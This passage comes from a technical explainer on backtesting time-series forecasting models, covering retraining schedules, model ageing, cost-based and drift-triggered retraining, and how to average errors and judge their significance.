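If demand has settled at 100, the formula forecasts 100. Suppose a factory then opens and demand rises to 116 and stays there. After a week, both inputs are 116 and the forecast is 114.4. Without retraining, the forecast has risen by nine tenths of the jump in demand, leaving an error of only 1.6.

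Now suppose the factory runs every other day, so that demand alternates between 100 and 116. On a day with demand of 116, both inputs are 116, because the day a week before tomorrow was also a working day. The formula forecasts 114.4 for tomorrow, but demand is 100. On a day with demand of 100, it forecasts 100 for the next day, but demand is 116. The average error is 15.2, and giving the formula the latest measurements can't reduce it, because the formula forecasts high demand after high demand. Once the training data included enough of the new pattern, retraining could replace the formula with 216 minus today's demand, which forecasts this pattern exactly.

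The classification experiments of Celik and Vanschoren, whose never-updated model failed after a sudden change in artificial data, support the general point.

Electricity price forecasters often retrain their models daily, partly in response to such changes. *Forecasting electricity prices with machine learning* (2020) describes two options, estimating the coefficients once or re-estimating them for each day's forecast. It uses the second to adapt to changes in the market and in how strongly outside factors affect the price, and notes that related studies seldom did this. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* also criticizes many studies for training a model once and using it for the whole test period.

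These are good reasons for a backtest to retrain daily if its users will do so. But the fact that daily retraining is common isn't evidence that it is more accurate than weekly retraining. Price forecasters may retrain daily because it takes little computing time. In *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026), the slowest daily refit takes two minutes on a single processor thread, and the fastest method takes one to three seconds. Two minutes hardly matters to a company that makes one forecast a day, but in a one-year backtest it adds up to about 12 hours, compared with at most 18 minutes for the fastest method.

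Retraining can also require many fits. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* fits a separate model for each hour of the day and refits all 24 every day from 30 December 2016 to the end of 2021. That is 1,828 days, or 43,872 fits for each method in each market.

*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* refits its models every 14 days and gives them new price data in between. Each refit trains 11 models: one for the price itself, nine for its quantiles and a classifier. Over the 257-day test, this takes 209 trainings, compared with 2,827 for daily refits. Running both schedules on the same prices, with several random starts for any model whose results depend on the start, would show whether the other 2,618 trainings improve the forecasts and by how much.

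## Forecasting between retrainings

Between retrainings, a model's forecasts change only through context updates, which a backtest has to reproduce. The tester also has to decide how often the model forecasts and how long it can go without retraining.

### What a fixed model still receives

How the team updates the inputs between retrainings depends on the model. TACTiS takes the latest stretch of each series directly as input. A linear regression or a set of boosted trees uses a table of features, such as yesterday's demand and the average of the last three days, which the team has to recompute from the newest data. Calendar inputs also have to be updated, since a forecast for Saturday needs Saturday's values.

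Exponential smoothing carries a running summary of the past, called its state. In the simplest version this is a single level, which is also the forecast:

new level = α × latest observation + (1 − α) × old level

If α is 0.3 and the level is 100, an observation of 116 moves the level to 104.8. A context update like this changes only the level and keeps the α estimated in training. In statsmodels, a Python statistics package, the *append* method performs this kind of update by passing new observations through a fitted model. It keeps the parameters unless the user asks for a refit.

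### Three forecasts of the same quarter

A guide to forecasting in statsmodels predicts American inflation from its value one quarter earlier. Training on 162 quarters, up to the second quarter of 1999, gives

next quarter's inflation = 1.1621 + 0.7242 × (this quarter's inflation)

The model forecasts 2.5526 per cent for the third quarter, and inflation turns out to be 3.35. There are now three ways to forecast the fourth quarter:

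| What the model receives | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.1621 + 0.7242 × 2.5526 | 3.011 |
| Context update | 1.1621 + 0.7242 × 3.35 | 3.588 |
| Retraining | 1.1715 + 0.7232 × 3.35 | 3.594 |

The first model uses its own forecast in place of the missing observation. The new observation raises the forecast by 0.577 points, and re-estimating the parameters adds only 0.006, because one more quarter hardly changes an estimate based on 162. If the first model never receives new data, its forecasts drift towards 4.21 per cent and stay there, regardless of actual inflation.

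Inflation in the fourth quarter was 2.85 per cent, so the model that received no new data was the closest. Newer data gave no clear advantage on this series over the following decade either. The root mean squared error was 3.29 for forecasts one quarter ahead, 3.42 for two and 3.28 for three, though a few large errors around the 2008 financial crisis may dominate all three figures. The guide also concludes that re-estimating the parameters would have reduced the errors slightly, but both of the runs it prints keep the parameters fixed, so they don't test this.

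### The update function in MLForecast

Nixtla's forecasting library MLForecast has an *update* function that does the same job for machine-learning models. It adds the new observations to each series and recomputes the lags, rolling averages and date features. Nixtla's tutorial calls this "incremental learning", which is misleading because the trained model's parameters don't change.

A developer at Nixtla uses a daily series to explain the benefit of giving a model recent values without retraining it. If the user trained the model on data through last week and wants a forecast for next week, the model has to forecast 14 days ahead. With this week's values, it has to forecast only seven. Skipping the context update therefore lengthens the horizon, and skipping retraining leaves an older model in use, so a backtest that skips both can't show which one increased the error.

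Nixtla's tutorial compares updating with retraining on one monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition. It trains boosted trees on 36 months, then adds one month at a time and forecasts the next 12 months. These are the mean absolute errors:

| New months added | Update only | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,241 | 1,260 |
| 2 | 1,556 | 1,798 |
| 3 | 1,365 | 1,089 |
| Average | 1,387 | 1,382 |

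The third row is too little evidence for the tutorial's suggestion that the model had begun to benefit from retraining. The three test periods share ten of their twelve months, they all come from one series, and the averages are almost equal. The example is useful for learning the mechanics, but it can't show how often to retrain. A proper comparison could use the *refit* setting in MLForecast's backtesting function, which either retrains the model at every origin or trains it once and only updates the context.

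### How far apart to place the origins

The time between forecasts is a separate choice from the horizon, although software often ties them together. Salesforce's *merlion.evaluate package*, which simulates the live use of a model, has separate settings for retraining, forecasting and the horizon. If the user doesn't set the time between forecasts, it equals the horizon. The documentation for TH Köln's *backtesting.validation.backtesting forecaster* explains what happens otherwise: a shorter spacing gives several forecasts for the same date, and a longer one leaves some dates without any. For a 24-hour horizon:

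| Time between forecasts | Forecasts for each hour of demand | Forecasts in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 336 |
| 12 hours | 2 | 28 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 14 |
| 48 hours | 1 for half the hours, 0 for the rest | 7 |

Overlapping forecasts show how the forecast for a fixed date changes as the date approaches. In the inflation example, the model forecasts the first quarter of 2000 three times, as 3.34, 3.76 and then 3.23 per cent. The outcome was 3.76 per cent, so the last update made the forecast worse. When a model forecasts one hour's demand 24 times, the forecasts aren't independent tests, because they are all compared with the same outcome.

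Leaving gaps between forecasts saves computation and does little harm if the remaining dates are representative. Forecasts made every 48 hours cover each day of the week once a fortnight, whereas weekly forecasts always fall on the same day.

A less obvious drawback of setting the spacing equal to the horizon, as *TACTiS* does, is that it can make the effects of forecast distance and time of day hard to separate. Every electricity forecast starts at midnight and runs for 24 hours, so the early morning is always forecast a few hours ahead and the late evening almost a day ahead. If the evening errors are larger, the cause could be the distance ahead or the evening itself. A spacing of 25 hours would start each forecast one hour later in the day than the last and gradually separate the two effects, but it would leave one hour in 25 without a forecast. A utility that always forecasts at midnight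 doesn't need this, because it will always forecast each hour of the day from the same distance.

### When forecasting is expensive

Models that forecast by drawing many possible futures can need a lot of computation even after training. TimeGrad, which *TACTiS* uses for comparison, generates each hour's values by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The hyperparameter search selected 100 steps, the maximum allowed, for all five datasets. One possible future for the next 24 hours therefore takes 24 × 100 = 2,400 sequential steps, and the search drew 100 such futures for every forecast. TACTiS draws its values one after another, each depending on those before it, so a single 24-hour future for 321 electricity series takes 7,704 draws. A computer can generate several futures in parallel, but the steps within each future must run in order.

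With many series, forecasting can take most of the computing time even when the model is small. It did for Zanotti's plain feedforward network, so halving the number of forecast origins would save more time than halving the number of retrainings.

### Error as a function of model age

Let E(a) be the average error of forecasts made when the model's age is a, counted in forecasting periods since its training cut-off. If the team retrains every k periods and forecasts once per period, the ages 0 to k − 1 occur equally often. The average error in the backtest is then

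A(k) = [E(0) + E(1) + ... + E(k − 1)] / k

Suppose a utility forecasts daily and its error starts at 5 and grows by 0.1 for each day of age:

| Retraining | Ages tested, in days | Average error A(k) | Error at the oldest age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 0 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
| Every 7 days | 0 to 6 | 5.30 | 5.6 |
| Every 14 days | 0 to 13 | 5.65 | 6.3 |
| Every 30 days | 0 to 29 | 6.45 | 7.9 |

A backtest that retrains at every origin measures only E(0), the error of a newly trained model. For this utility, E(0) is 5.0, but the average error in use is 6.45 if the utility retrains monthly. If each training also takes three days, the model is already three days old when it enters use, and the average rises to 6.75.

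Backtesting with the wrong retraining schedule can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Suppose a second model has an error of 5.2 when new, but its error grows by only 0.02 a day. With daily retraining, the first model has the lower error in the backtest (5.0 versus 5.2), but with weekly retraining the second does (5.26 versus 5.30). A similar pattern occurs outside forecasting. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained many kinds of neural network on dated photographs and texts, and the networks that were most accurate on data from their own training period tended to lose accuracy fastest on later data.

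Comparisons of retraining intervals, such as the one in *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting*, report A(k) rather than E(a). Two values of A(k) give a rough idea of E(a) between those intervals. In the table above, the average error at ages 7 to 13 is 2 × 5.65 − 5.30 = 6.0. The subtraction magnifies any random variation from training, so this method works poorly when the two averages are nearly equal.

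Some published curves are running averages as well. In *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference*, Kurafeeva, Hartung and colleagues (2026) predict airflow in a large screened citrus orchard with fast models that imitate a slow physical simulation. They plot error from 30 minutes to four hours after each model's creation, but each point is the average of all the errors up to that time. When error grows in a straight line, such a curve rises only half as fast as the error, so an old model looks more accurate than it is.

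In their system, some training jobs wait in a queue on a shared supercomputer, so the last model to arrive can have the oldest data. The system therefore records the training cut-off with every model and installs a new one only if its cut-off is later than the current model's. It is worth storing the cut-off with every forecast in a backtest too, because subtracting it from the forecast date gives the model's age.

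### Old models or hard Sundays?

The TACTiS electricity schedule ties the model's age to the weekday, from 0 on Monday to 6 on Sunday. Suppose the average errors from Monday to Sunday are

5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6

If the error rises by 0.1 a day from Monday to Sunday between weekly retrainings, the model may be ageing by 0.1 a day while all weekdays are equally hard to forecast. It may instead not be ageing at all, with each day 0.1 harder than the one before. Or each day might be 0.2 harder than the last while the model somehow improves by 0.1 a day. All three explanations fit the data perfectly. If the error is the sum of a weekday effect D and an age effect G, we can only measure D(Monday) + G(0), D(Tuesday) + G(1) and so on. More data from this schedule would measure those seven sums more precisely without separating their parts. The difference matters because daily retraining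 would cut the average error by 0.3 in the first case and by nothing in the second.

Some days of the week are harder to forecast than others. In *A hybrid model for day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (2023), errors tend to grow over the weekend. *Improving Power Generation Efficiency using Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports errors in household electricity forecasts by day of the week. Most of the neural networks do best on a working day, but two simpler methods do best on Sunday. Estimating the day-of-week effect from one model and subtracting it from another's errors would therefore be risky.

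One remedy is to stagger the cut-offs by retraining every six days, which would cover the same 42 days with seven trainings instead of six. The retraining day would move from Monday to Sunday, then Saturday, and so on, so each model age from 0 to 5 days would fall on each weekday exactly once. The team could then compare ages over the same weekdays, although one forecast date per combination of age and weekday is very little data.

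A more thorough version keeps the weekly interval and runs the backtest seven times, each time with a different retraining day. Once all seven runs have started, every date has forecasts from models of all seven ages. Over six weeks this takes 42 trainings, which is still few compared with the 250 in the search.

The team can also keep running its old models, which needs no extra training. In the sixth week of the electricity backtest, six models exist, and on Monday their ages are 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 days. If they all forecast the same day from the same recent demand, neither the weekday nor the weather can explain a difference between them. Using every available model in every week takes 147 forecast runs instead of 42. The ages on any one date are a week apart, so the comparison shows whether last week's model was worse, but not how accuracy changes within a model's first six days.

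Holzinger and Colletti arrange results of this kind in a "temporal drift matrix", with one row for each training cut-off and one column for each test period. Each column compares models of different ages on the same data. The training window expands with each cut-off, so the older models were also trained on less data. Holzinger and Colletti average results over three or five random starts, so that a poor result from one training run isn't mistaken for ageing.

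### How fast do models age?

*PowerNet* (2019) gives a simple ageing curve by testing one trained network for electricity demand on data from July. The network's error rises to 10 per cent within about a day and a half, stays near 11 per cent for more than three weeks and reaches 13 per cent at the end. Each model age occurs on only one date, so the error may have risen at the end because the last days of July were hard to forecast, rather than because the model had aged.

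*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by choosing the training dates at random. It paired each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices with four kinds of model, and ran 20,000 trials for each of the 128 pairs. Each trial trained a model on the year before a random date, tested it after a random delay, and divided its mean squared error by the error at the time of training.

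They found degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs, even though they had picked datasets without abrupt changes and models that fitted well at first. That figure doesn't measure how much worse the forecasts became. Some models performed steadily for years, some got worse gradually, and some failed suddenly after performing well for a long time. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while a linear regression trained on the same data remained accurate. A retraining interval that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

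Vela and colleagues also found errors that rose and fell yearly, and cases where the spread between good and bad results changed as models aged. Some of this could come from dividing each model's error by its error at training time. Suppose a model's squared error is always 1 in summer and 2 in winter, however old the model is. Six months after training, the ratio is 2 for a model trained in summer and 0.5 for one trained in winter. After a year, both ratios are back to 1. The spread therefore widens and narrows every year even though neither model has got worse. Choosing training dates at random doesn't solve this, but comparing old and new models on the same dates would.

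Zhou (2025), in *Concept drift of simple forecast models as a diagnostic*, made that comparison for the weather. He trained simple linear models on the 1950s and on the 2000s and tested both on the same days from 2020 to 2024. For air pressure over western Europe, the older version's error was 0.09 per cent higher when the model used only the previous day's pressure at the same place, and 0.25 per cent higher when it also used the surrounding pressure pattern. Elsewhere he gives a difference of 1.81 per cent for the model that used the surrounding pattern, perhaps for another region or season, and 3.11 per cent for slow movements lasting more than six days. Even the largest difference is small for training data fifty years older, and part of it may reflect poorer weather records before the satellite era.

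Modern weather networks also seem to lose accuracy slowly after training. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) compares several of them with HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based forecast, on the same dates. All the networks had their largest errors in 2020 and did better in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that 2020 was hard to forecast rather than that the networks were losing accuracy. Two networks, GraphCast and FourCastNet 3, were tested for a change after their training period, and neither showed a statistically significant one. The centre also keeps improving HRES, which should make a fixed network look worse by comparison over time, so the result is slightly stronger than it appears.

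The load on a company's computers can change whenever someone moves a program to another machine, unlike weather, which follows fixed physical laws. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked a fixed model's weekly errors on 16 series of processor and memory use. The error rose gradually on five machines. On others it only jumped in particular weeks, and in some cases it fell again without retraining because the series again resembled the training data.

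## Choosing when to retrain

If a utility knows how quickly its model loses accuracy and how much retraining costs, it can calculate how often to retrain. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that average error grows by 0.1 for each day of model age and each unit of error costs the utility $10 a day. Each extra day of age then adds s = $1 to the daily loss. Each retraining costs c = $50.

### The best fixed interval

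With a retraining every k days, the utility spends c/k a day on retraining. The model's age runs from 0 to k − 1 days and averages (k − 1)/2, so ageing costs s(k − 1)/2 a day. The total is

cost per day = c/k + s(k − 1)/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −c/k² + s/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

k = √(2c/s)

For this utility that is √100, or 10 days.

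| Retraining | Cost of retraining per day | Cost of ageing per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 days | $10.00 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| Every 7 days | $7.14 | $3.00 | $10.14 |
| Every 10 days | $5.00 | $4.50 | $9.50 |
| Every 14 days | $3.57 | $6.50 | $10.07 |
| Every 20 days | $2.50 | $9.50 | $12.00 |

The total changes little near the minimum, which helps because nobody knows s precisely. The utility would retrain every 5 days if it thought its model aged four times as fast as it does, and every 20 days if it thought the model aged a quarter as fast. Either mistake raises the total by only about a quarter.

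It follows from the formula that the utility could also time its retraining without knowing s in advance, by keeping a running total of the losses from ageing and retraining when the total reaches c. Over ten days, those losses are 0 + 1 + ... + 9 = $45, close to the $50 that a retraining costs. If the utility instead waited for a single day's loss to reach c, it would retrain only every 50 days, which would cost $25.50 a day.

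### When the formula gives the wrong interval

Some models don't lose accuracy at a steady rate after training. *Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (2022) compares retraining intervals for models that predict which graphics processors will fail. Retraining every three days worked about as well as retraining daily, but intervals of five, seven and nine days were clearly worse.

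Suppose a model's ageing costs nothing for the first m days and J dollars a day after that. Retraining every m days then costs c/m a day, never retraining costs about J a day, and one of these two is always the cheapest option. With m = 4 and c = $50, the utility should retrain every four days if J is more than $12.50 and never retrain otherwise.

The formula also does not account for sudden breaks. If a factory opens and changes the pattern of demand, a utility that retrains every k days waits k/2 days on average for its next retraining, however large the losses are.

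Expressing c and s in the same unit is often the hardest problem. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, suggests rough dollar figures. Retraining might cost $1,000, counting four hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour and an allowance for the risk of deploying a bad model. If outdated forecasts cost $500 a day, retraining is worthwhile when the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. Katz recommends doubling and halving each figure to see whether the decision changes. A firm that can't put a price on forecast errors can still compare error and computing cost at several retraining intervals, as Zanotti did for retail sales, and decide how much accuracy to give up for a lower cost.

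### Retraining on a signal

A firm can retrain when its model seems outdated instead of following a calendar. *Towards cost-sensitive adaptation* (Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl, 2015) treats each update as an investment. The old model keeps running beside the new one until the next update, and the gain is the difference between their errors. The cost can include computing, delayed predictions, collecting outcomes and moving data. The return on investment is the gain divided by the cost, and a firm can update less often when the return falls.

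In a test on eight months of hourly data from a chemical reactor, updating the model every hour gave the lowest error, but updating it every 54 hours gave the highest return on investment. The schedule with the highest return isn't always the best choice. If one schedule gains $100 at a cost of $10 and another gains $180 at a cost of $30, the second has a lower return but leaves the firm $60 better off.

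The signal for retraining can take several forms:

- An *error threshold* triggers retraining when the average of recent errors passes a fixed level.
- A *drift detector* looks for a statistical change in the data or the errors. ADWIN, for example, compares the older and newer parts of a window of errors and gives an alarm if their averages differ by more than chance would explain.
- A *staleness estimate* measures how much the firm loses by keeping the old model, so that it can weigh the loss against the cost of retraining.

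A drift detector may react to changes that don't matter. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of an estate agent whose customers ask only about mansions. A change in the price of studio apartments alters the data, but retraining would hardly improve the answers those customers get.

Their method, CARA (journal version 2024), therefore gives more weight to the model's mistakes on cases similar to those it now has to predict. It subtracts the same measure calculated on the training data, so a task that has always been hard doesn't trigger a retraining. The user has to state the cost of retraining in the same unit, for instance by treating five seconds of computing as equivalent to 150 wrong predictions.

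Mahadevan and Mathioudakis tried three rules. One retrains when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the running total does, and the third at a fixed interval. They set the threshold or interval on the first 25 of 100 batches of data and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage by which each policy's cost exceeded that of the best schedule chosen in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs:

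| Data | Current staleness | Running total | Tuned calendar | Never retrain | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8 | 40 | 64 | 17 | 286 |
| Flight delays | 6 | 5 | 5 | 141 | 86 |
| Forest cover | 26 | 28 | 38 | 189 | 74 |

The running total did much worse than current staleness on electricity prices, so the simple rule above doesn't suit every pattern of ageing. The costs in the table also favour CARA, because they are calculated with the same staleness estimate that CARA uses to decide when to retrain. ADWIN doesn't factor in the cost of retraining, but its predictions were more accurate on all three datasets. On forest cover, 80 per cent were correct, against 66 per cent for the current-staleness rule.

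In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) instead forecast how accurate the current model and possible replacements will be. They fit a small regression to the past scores of earlier models. A firm typically has no more than 10 to 20 such models. They then weigh the predicted gain against the cost of retraining, allowing for uncertainty in the prediction. The method beat existing ones on seven classification datasets. They also prove an upper limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings, but it can be very loose. For the utility above, the limit over 100 days is 92 retrainings, while the interval formula gives about 10.

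### Do signals beat a calendar?

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two approaches in 3,933 runs, published in August. The main experiment used artificial streams of 10,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and a new model took between 11 and 520 steps to enter service. These are the percentages of correct predictions after the change, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings:

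| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| Error threshold | 61.8 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| ADWIN | 61.4 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| Never retrain | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Retraining on a calendar schedule clearly worked better for sudden and gradual changes. When the pattern alternated every 1,000 steps, retraining based on an error threshold did better, though the difference could be due to chance. The calendar schedule also had the best average on two real datasets, one on network intrusions and one on loan defaults.

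The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up its allowed retrainings before anything had changed. With the shortest delay, it retrained 11.7 times on average before a sudden change and never afterwards. A longer delay improved its accuracy from 49.3 to 71.7 per cent, because it couldn't request another model until the previous one was ready. ADWIN retrained too rarely, and under gradual change it used only 30 per cent of its allowance.

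The strict cap on retrainings makes false alarms unusually harmful, because each one uses up a retraining that may be needed when a real change comes. A firm that pays for each retraining would waste money on a false alarm but could still retrain later. Dasari also found that the choice of policy hardly mattered if the model learned a little from every new observation, though that result comes from a linear model that received each outcome immediately.

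In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (April 2026), Katz reports much better results for a signal that compares two copies of a Bayesian model, which represents its parameters as probability distributions. The deployed copy stays fixed, while a shadow copy learns from new data. The "debt" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copies' distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It grows even when nothing changes, because the shadow copy keeps learning, so Katz subtracts the amount that is normal for the model's age.

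The simulation covered 200 periods and 72 combinations of change type, change frequency and retraining cost. A tuned threshold on the adjusted debt beat a tuned calendar in all 72 and cost 32 per cent less on average. CUSUM is an older method that adds up excess errors and gives an alarm when the total passes a limit. The debt threshold beat it in 58 of the 72 combinations, but by only 2.5 per cent on average. When Katz used a much lower retraining cost, the debt threshold beat CUSUM in only 26.

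The calendar schedule may have been a weak baseline. In separate runs without any change, it retrained about 47 times and cost three times as much as never retraining. A well-chosen interval should have avoided this. The simulation also used a one-input regression, for which Katz could calculate the debt exactly.

Katz also tested a rule that retrains when the expected loss over the next period exceeds the cost of retraining. It beat CUSUM in only 6 of the 72 combinations. One likely reason is that the rule leaves out losses in later periods, the mistake described earlier, so it can retrain too late.

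The most relevant test for neural forecasting models is in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2027), released in September 2026 ahead of a 2027 conference. Its method, PILOT, trains a small network to predict whether the average squared error will be higher over the next 48 hours than over the last 48. The network's inputs are recent errors from forecasts whose full horizon has passed. PILOT retrains the forecasting model when the network's score is unusually high, but waits at least 100 hours between retrainings.

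Kwak and colleagues tested seven policies on eight datasets with three forecasting models. PILOT had the best average rank with each model. It beat a tuned calendar on six of the eight datasets with two of the models, and on five with the third. With DLinear, a simple linear model, PILOT's error was at most 1.2 per cent lower than the calendar's. With iTransformer, the largest reduction was 5.5 per cent, but on exchange rates PILOT's error was 12.5 per cent higher than the calendar's, and a policy of never retraining beat both. With TimesNet, a convolutional network, PILOT's overall advantage over the calendar wasn't statistically significant.

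To test whether timing explained the gains, PILOT was also compared with a schedule that spaced the same number of retrainings evenly over the test period. With DLinear, PILOT beat this schedule on seven of eight datasets, but the evenly spaced schedule did suspiciously badly. On one dataset it scored 0.562 with about 17 retrainings, while the ordinary calendar scored 0.451 with 16 (lower is better). Such similar schedules shouldn't differ so much, so this comparison is weak evidence that PILOT chooses good moments to retrain.

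*Prepared for the Unknown* covers a case from October 2025 at the Dutch bank ING, which forecasts processor and memory use two weeks ahead and retrains its models monthly. The researchers replaced the monthly schedule with FEDD, a detector that compares features of the recent series, such as its variance and autocorrelation, with those of an earlier eight-week window. If FEDD gave an alarm, they retrained the model at the end of that week. This cut retrainings by 50 to 67 per cent. The error fell on seven of the 16 series, stayed the same on one and rose on eight.

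Most of the increases in error were below 4 per cent, but on one machine, whose load changed often and briefly, the error rose by 5.7 per cent for processor use and 19.2 per cent for memory. After each alarm, FEDD stopped working until it had collected enough new data, so it seems to have missed changes in the meantime. The first retraining may also have come too early to include much of the new pattern. The researchers recommend keeping periodic retraining for series like these. They didn't test a periodic schedule with as few retrainings as FEDD, so the savings may come from retraining less often rather than from choosing better moments.

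### How to backtest a trigger

A trigger sets the cut-offs τ2, τ3 and so on as the backtest runs, so the tester doesn't fix them in advance. Its threshold, window length and minimum wait between retrainings are hyperparameters, so the tester has to choose them with data from before τ1. Trying ten thresholds on the test period and reporting the best would leak information, just as a late hyperparameter search would.

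The data used to set the threshold should include both disruptions and quiet periods, since quiet data alone provides little evidence of how fast the trigger reacts. The errors should also come from data the model hasn't trained on. Errors on training data are usually too small, so a threshold based on them would cause constant false alarms. Kwak and colleagues therefore set aside a separate stretch of 5 to 10 per cent of the data to train PILOT's scorer.

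The backtest then has to respect two delays. If forecasts reach h days ahead, outcomes take d days to arrive and a new model takes g days to enter service, then:

```
error of a forecast made at time u:     usable from u + h + d
model ordered at time t:                in use from t + g
```

Suppose h = 7, d = 2 and g = 3, and the trigger needs five bad forecasts in a row. If demand changes just before today's forecast, the fifth bad forecast comes four days from now. Its full error is known nine days later, and the new model enters service three days after that. The utility therefore uses the old model for 16 days after the change. A backtest that assumed each error was known immediately and the model was replaced without delay would show a delay of only four days.

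*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed outcomes can make a trigger useless. In a simulation of about 34 days, an alarm based on falling precision went off several steps late when outcomes took a week to arrive, and never went off when they took a month.

The utility can react sooner by checking the error on the first day of each seven-day forecast, without waiting for the other six. It should compare those errors only with earlier first-day errors, because forecasts one day ahead are usually more accurate than forecasts seven days ahead. A detector that monitors the series itself, like ING's, also avoids waiting for the forecast horizon to pass. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) keep signals based on forecast errors separate from signals based on the series, and include an automatic test that outcome-based calculations use only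 outcomes that have already arrived.

Sadeghian and colleagues also try each new model on part of the incoming cases before using it for all of them, and return to the old one if the new one does worse. A firm that makes such checks should include them in g and in the cost of retraining. But when a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, removing the checks improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams.

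A delay affects a calendar schedule less. If ageing is linear, the delay adds s × g to the daily cost whatever the interval, so the best k stays the same. The exception is a delay longer than the interval. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but each retrained model took 520 steps to enter service. Since only one retraining could run at a time, every other one was skipped, leaving about 10 of the planned 20.

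A trigger should be compared with a tuned calendar as well as with one that has the same number of retrainings. The tester can make these comparisons with little computation by training a model from scratch at every possible cut-off and storing its forecasts for all later dates. For weekly cut-offs over a year, this takes 52 trainings and 1,378 model-weeks of forecasts. The tester can then replay any calendar or trigger by choosing which stored forecasts to use. This doesn't work with warm starts, where each model depends on the ones before it.

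The stored forecasts can also be used to find the schedule with the lowest cost in hindsight, as Mahadevan and Mathioudakis do by dynamic programming. No real trigger could reliably match that schedule, but it sets a limit on how much a trigger could save. On their flight-delay data, the tuned calendar's cost was only 5 per cent higher than the best schedule's, so even a perfect trigger would have saved little.

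## Averaging the errors and judging whether a difference is real

After a backtest, the team averages each model's forecast errors into one score. For the TACTiS electricity schedule, the errors come from 42 forecast dates and six sets of parameters, each used for only a week. The score therefore estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure (this tuning search, then retraining every Monday and forecasting every midnight) rather than that of any one trained network. If the utility starts retraining monthly, the score no longer describes its procedure. The score is also a poor guide to the network the utility trained last night, because that training may have gone unusually well or badly.

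### What to average over

Suppose a utility serves a city that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours a day and three villages that use 10 each, and compares two models:

| Model | Error for the city | Error for each village | Mean error | Mean error as a share of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 13.25 | 8.75% |
| B | 40 | 2 | 11.50 | 16% |

B has the lower error in megawatt-hours, but A has the lower error in percentages. A utility that buys power for all four places should care mostly about the city, so it should prefer B. An engineer who plans the equipment in each village should prefer A.

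The same thing happens in *TACTiS*. The CRPS-Sum scores only the total across series, while the ordinary CRPS scores each series relative to its average size. On FRED-MD, exponential smoothing beats TACTiS by CRPS-Sum (0.037 against 0.042) but loses to it by CRPS (0.050 against 0.048). Both gaps are smaller than the standard errors of about 0.01, so neither ranking is reliable.

The team can also average by forecast or by round. The two averages agree on a fixed calendar, because every round has the same number of forecasts, but a trigger makes the rounds unequal in length. Suppose three rounds contain 7, 7 and 2 forecasts, with average errors of 4, 4 and 10 for model A and 5, 5 and 6 for model B. Model A is better when averaging by forecast (4.75 against 5.13), but model B is better when averaging by round (5.33 against 6.00), because the short third round counts as much as the others. A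 utility that loses money on every bad day should average by forecast. Round averages are more useful for estimating the score's uncertainty.

Drouin and colleagues also rank the six models in every round of every dataset and average the ranks. By CRPS-Sum, TACTiS has the best average rank, 1.6, followed by GPVar, a recurrent network, with 2.7. Averaging ranks prevents a dataset with large errors from dominating the result, but a 1 per cent lower error then counts as much as a 50 per cent lower error if both give the same rank.

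### Why 42 forecasts are not 42 trials

If Monday's training goes badly, all seven forecasts in that round suffer. Let ρ be the correlation between two errors from the same round. If the rounds are otherwise independent, n forecasts in rounds of m are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 42 electricity forecasts are worth 42/4, or 10.5. With ρ = 1, they are worth six.

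Overlapping horizons also link the errors, because the forecasts share outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) repeats the result that, if the forecasts are ideal, the errors of k-step-ahead forecasts are unrelated when their origins are at least k steps apart. The TACTiS forecasts don't overlap.

Neighbouring rounds may also have similar errors, since they share most of their training data and perhaps similar weather. All six rounds also use the hyperparameters from one search. A poor configuration would raise all six errors by a similar amount, so no formula based on the spread between rounds can detect it. The standard errors below therefore apply to a backtest with these hyperparameters and leave out the variation that would come from repeating the search.

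### The Newey-West correction

A standard error describes how much an average would typically vary if the team could repeat the backtest on other, similar weeks. The usual formula assumes independent errors. The Newey-West correction, which Drouin and colleagues apply, adds the covariance between errors that lie a few rounds apart and gives less weight to more distant pairs. With Bartlett weights and three lags, the calculation for six rounds is:

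```
long-run variance = γ0 + 2 × (0.75 γ1 + 0.50 γ2 + 0.25 γ3)
standard error    = √(long-run variance / 6)
```

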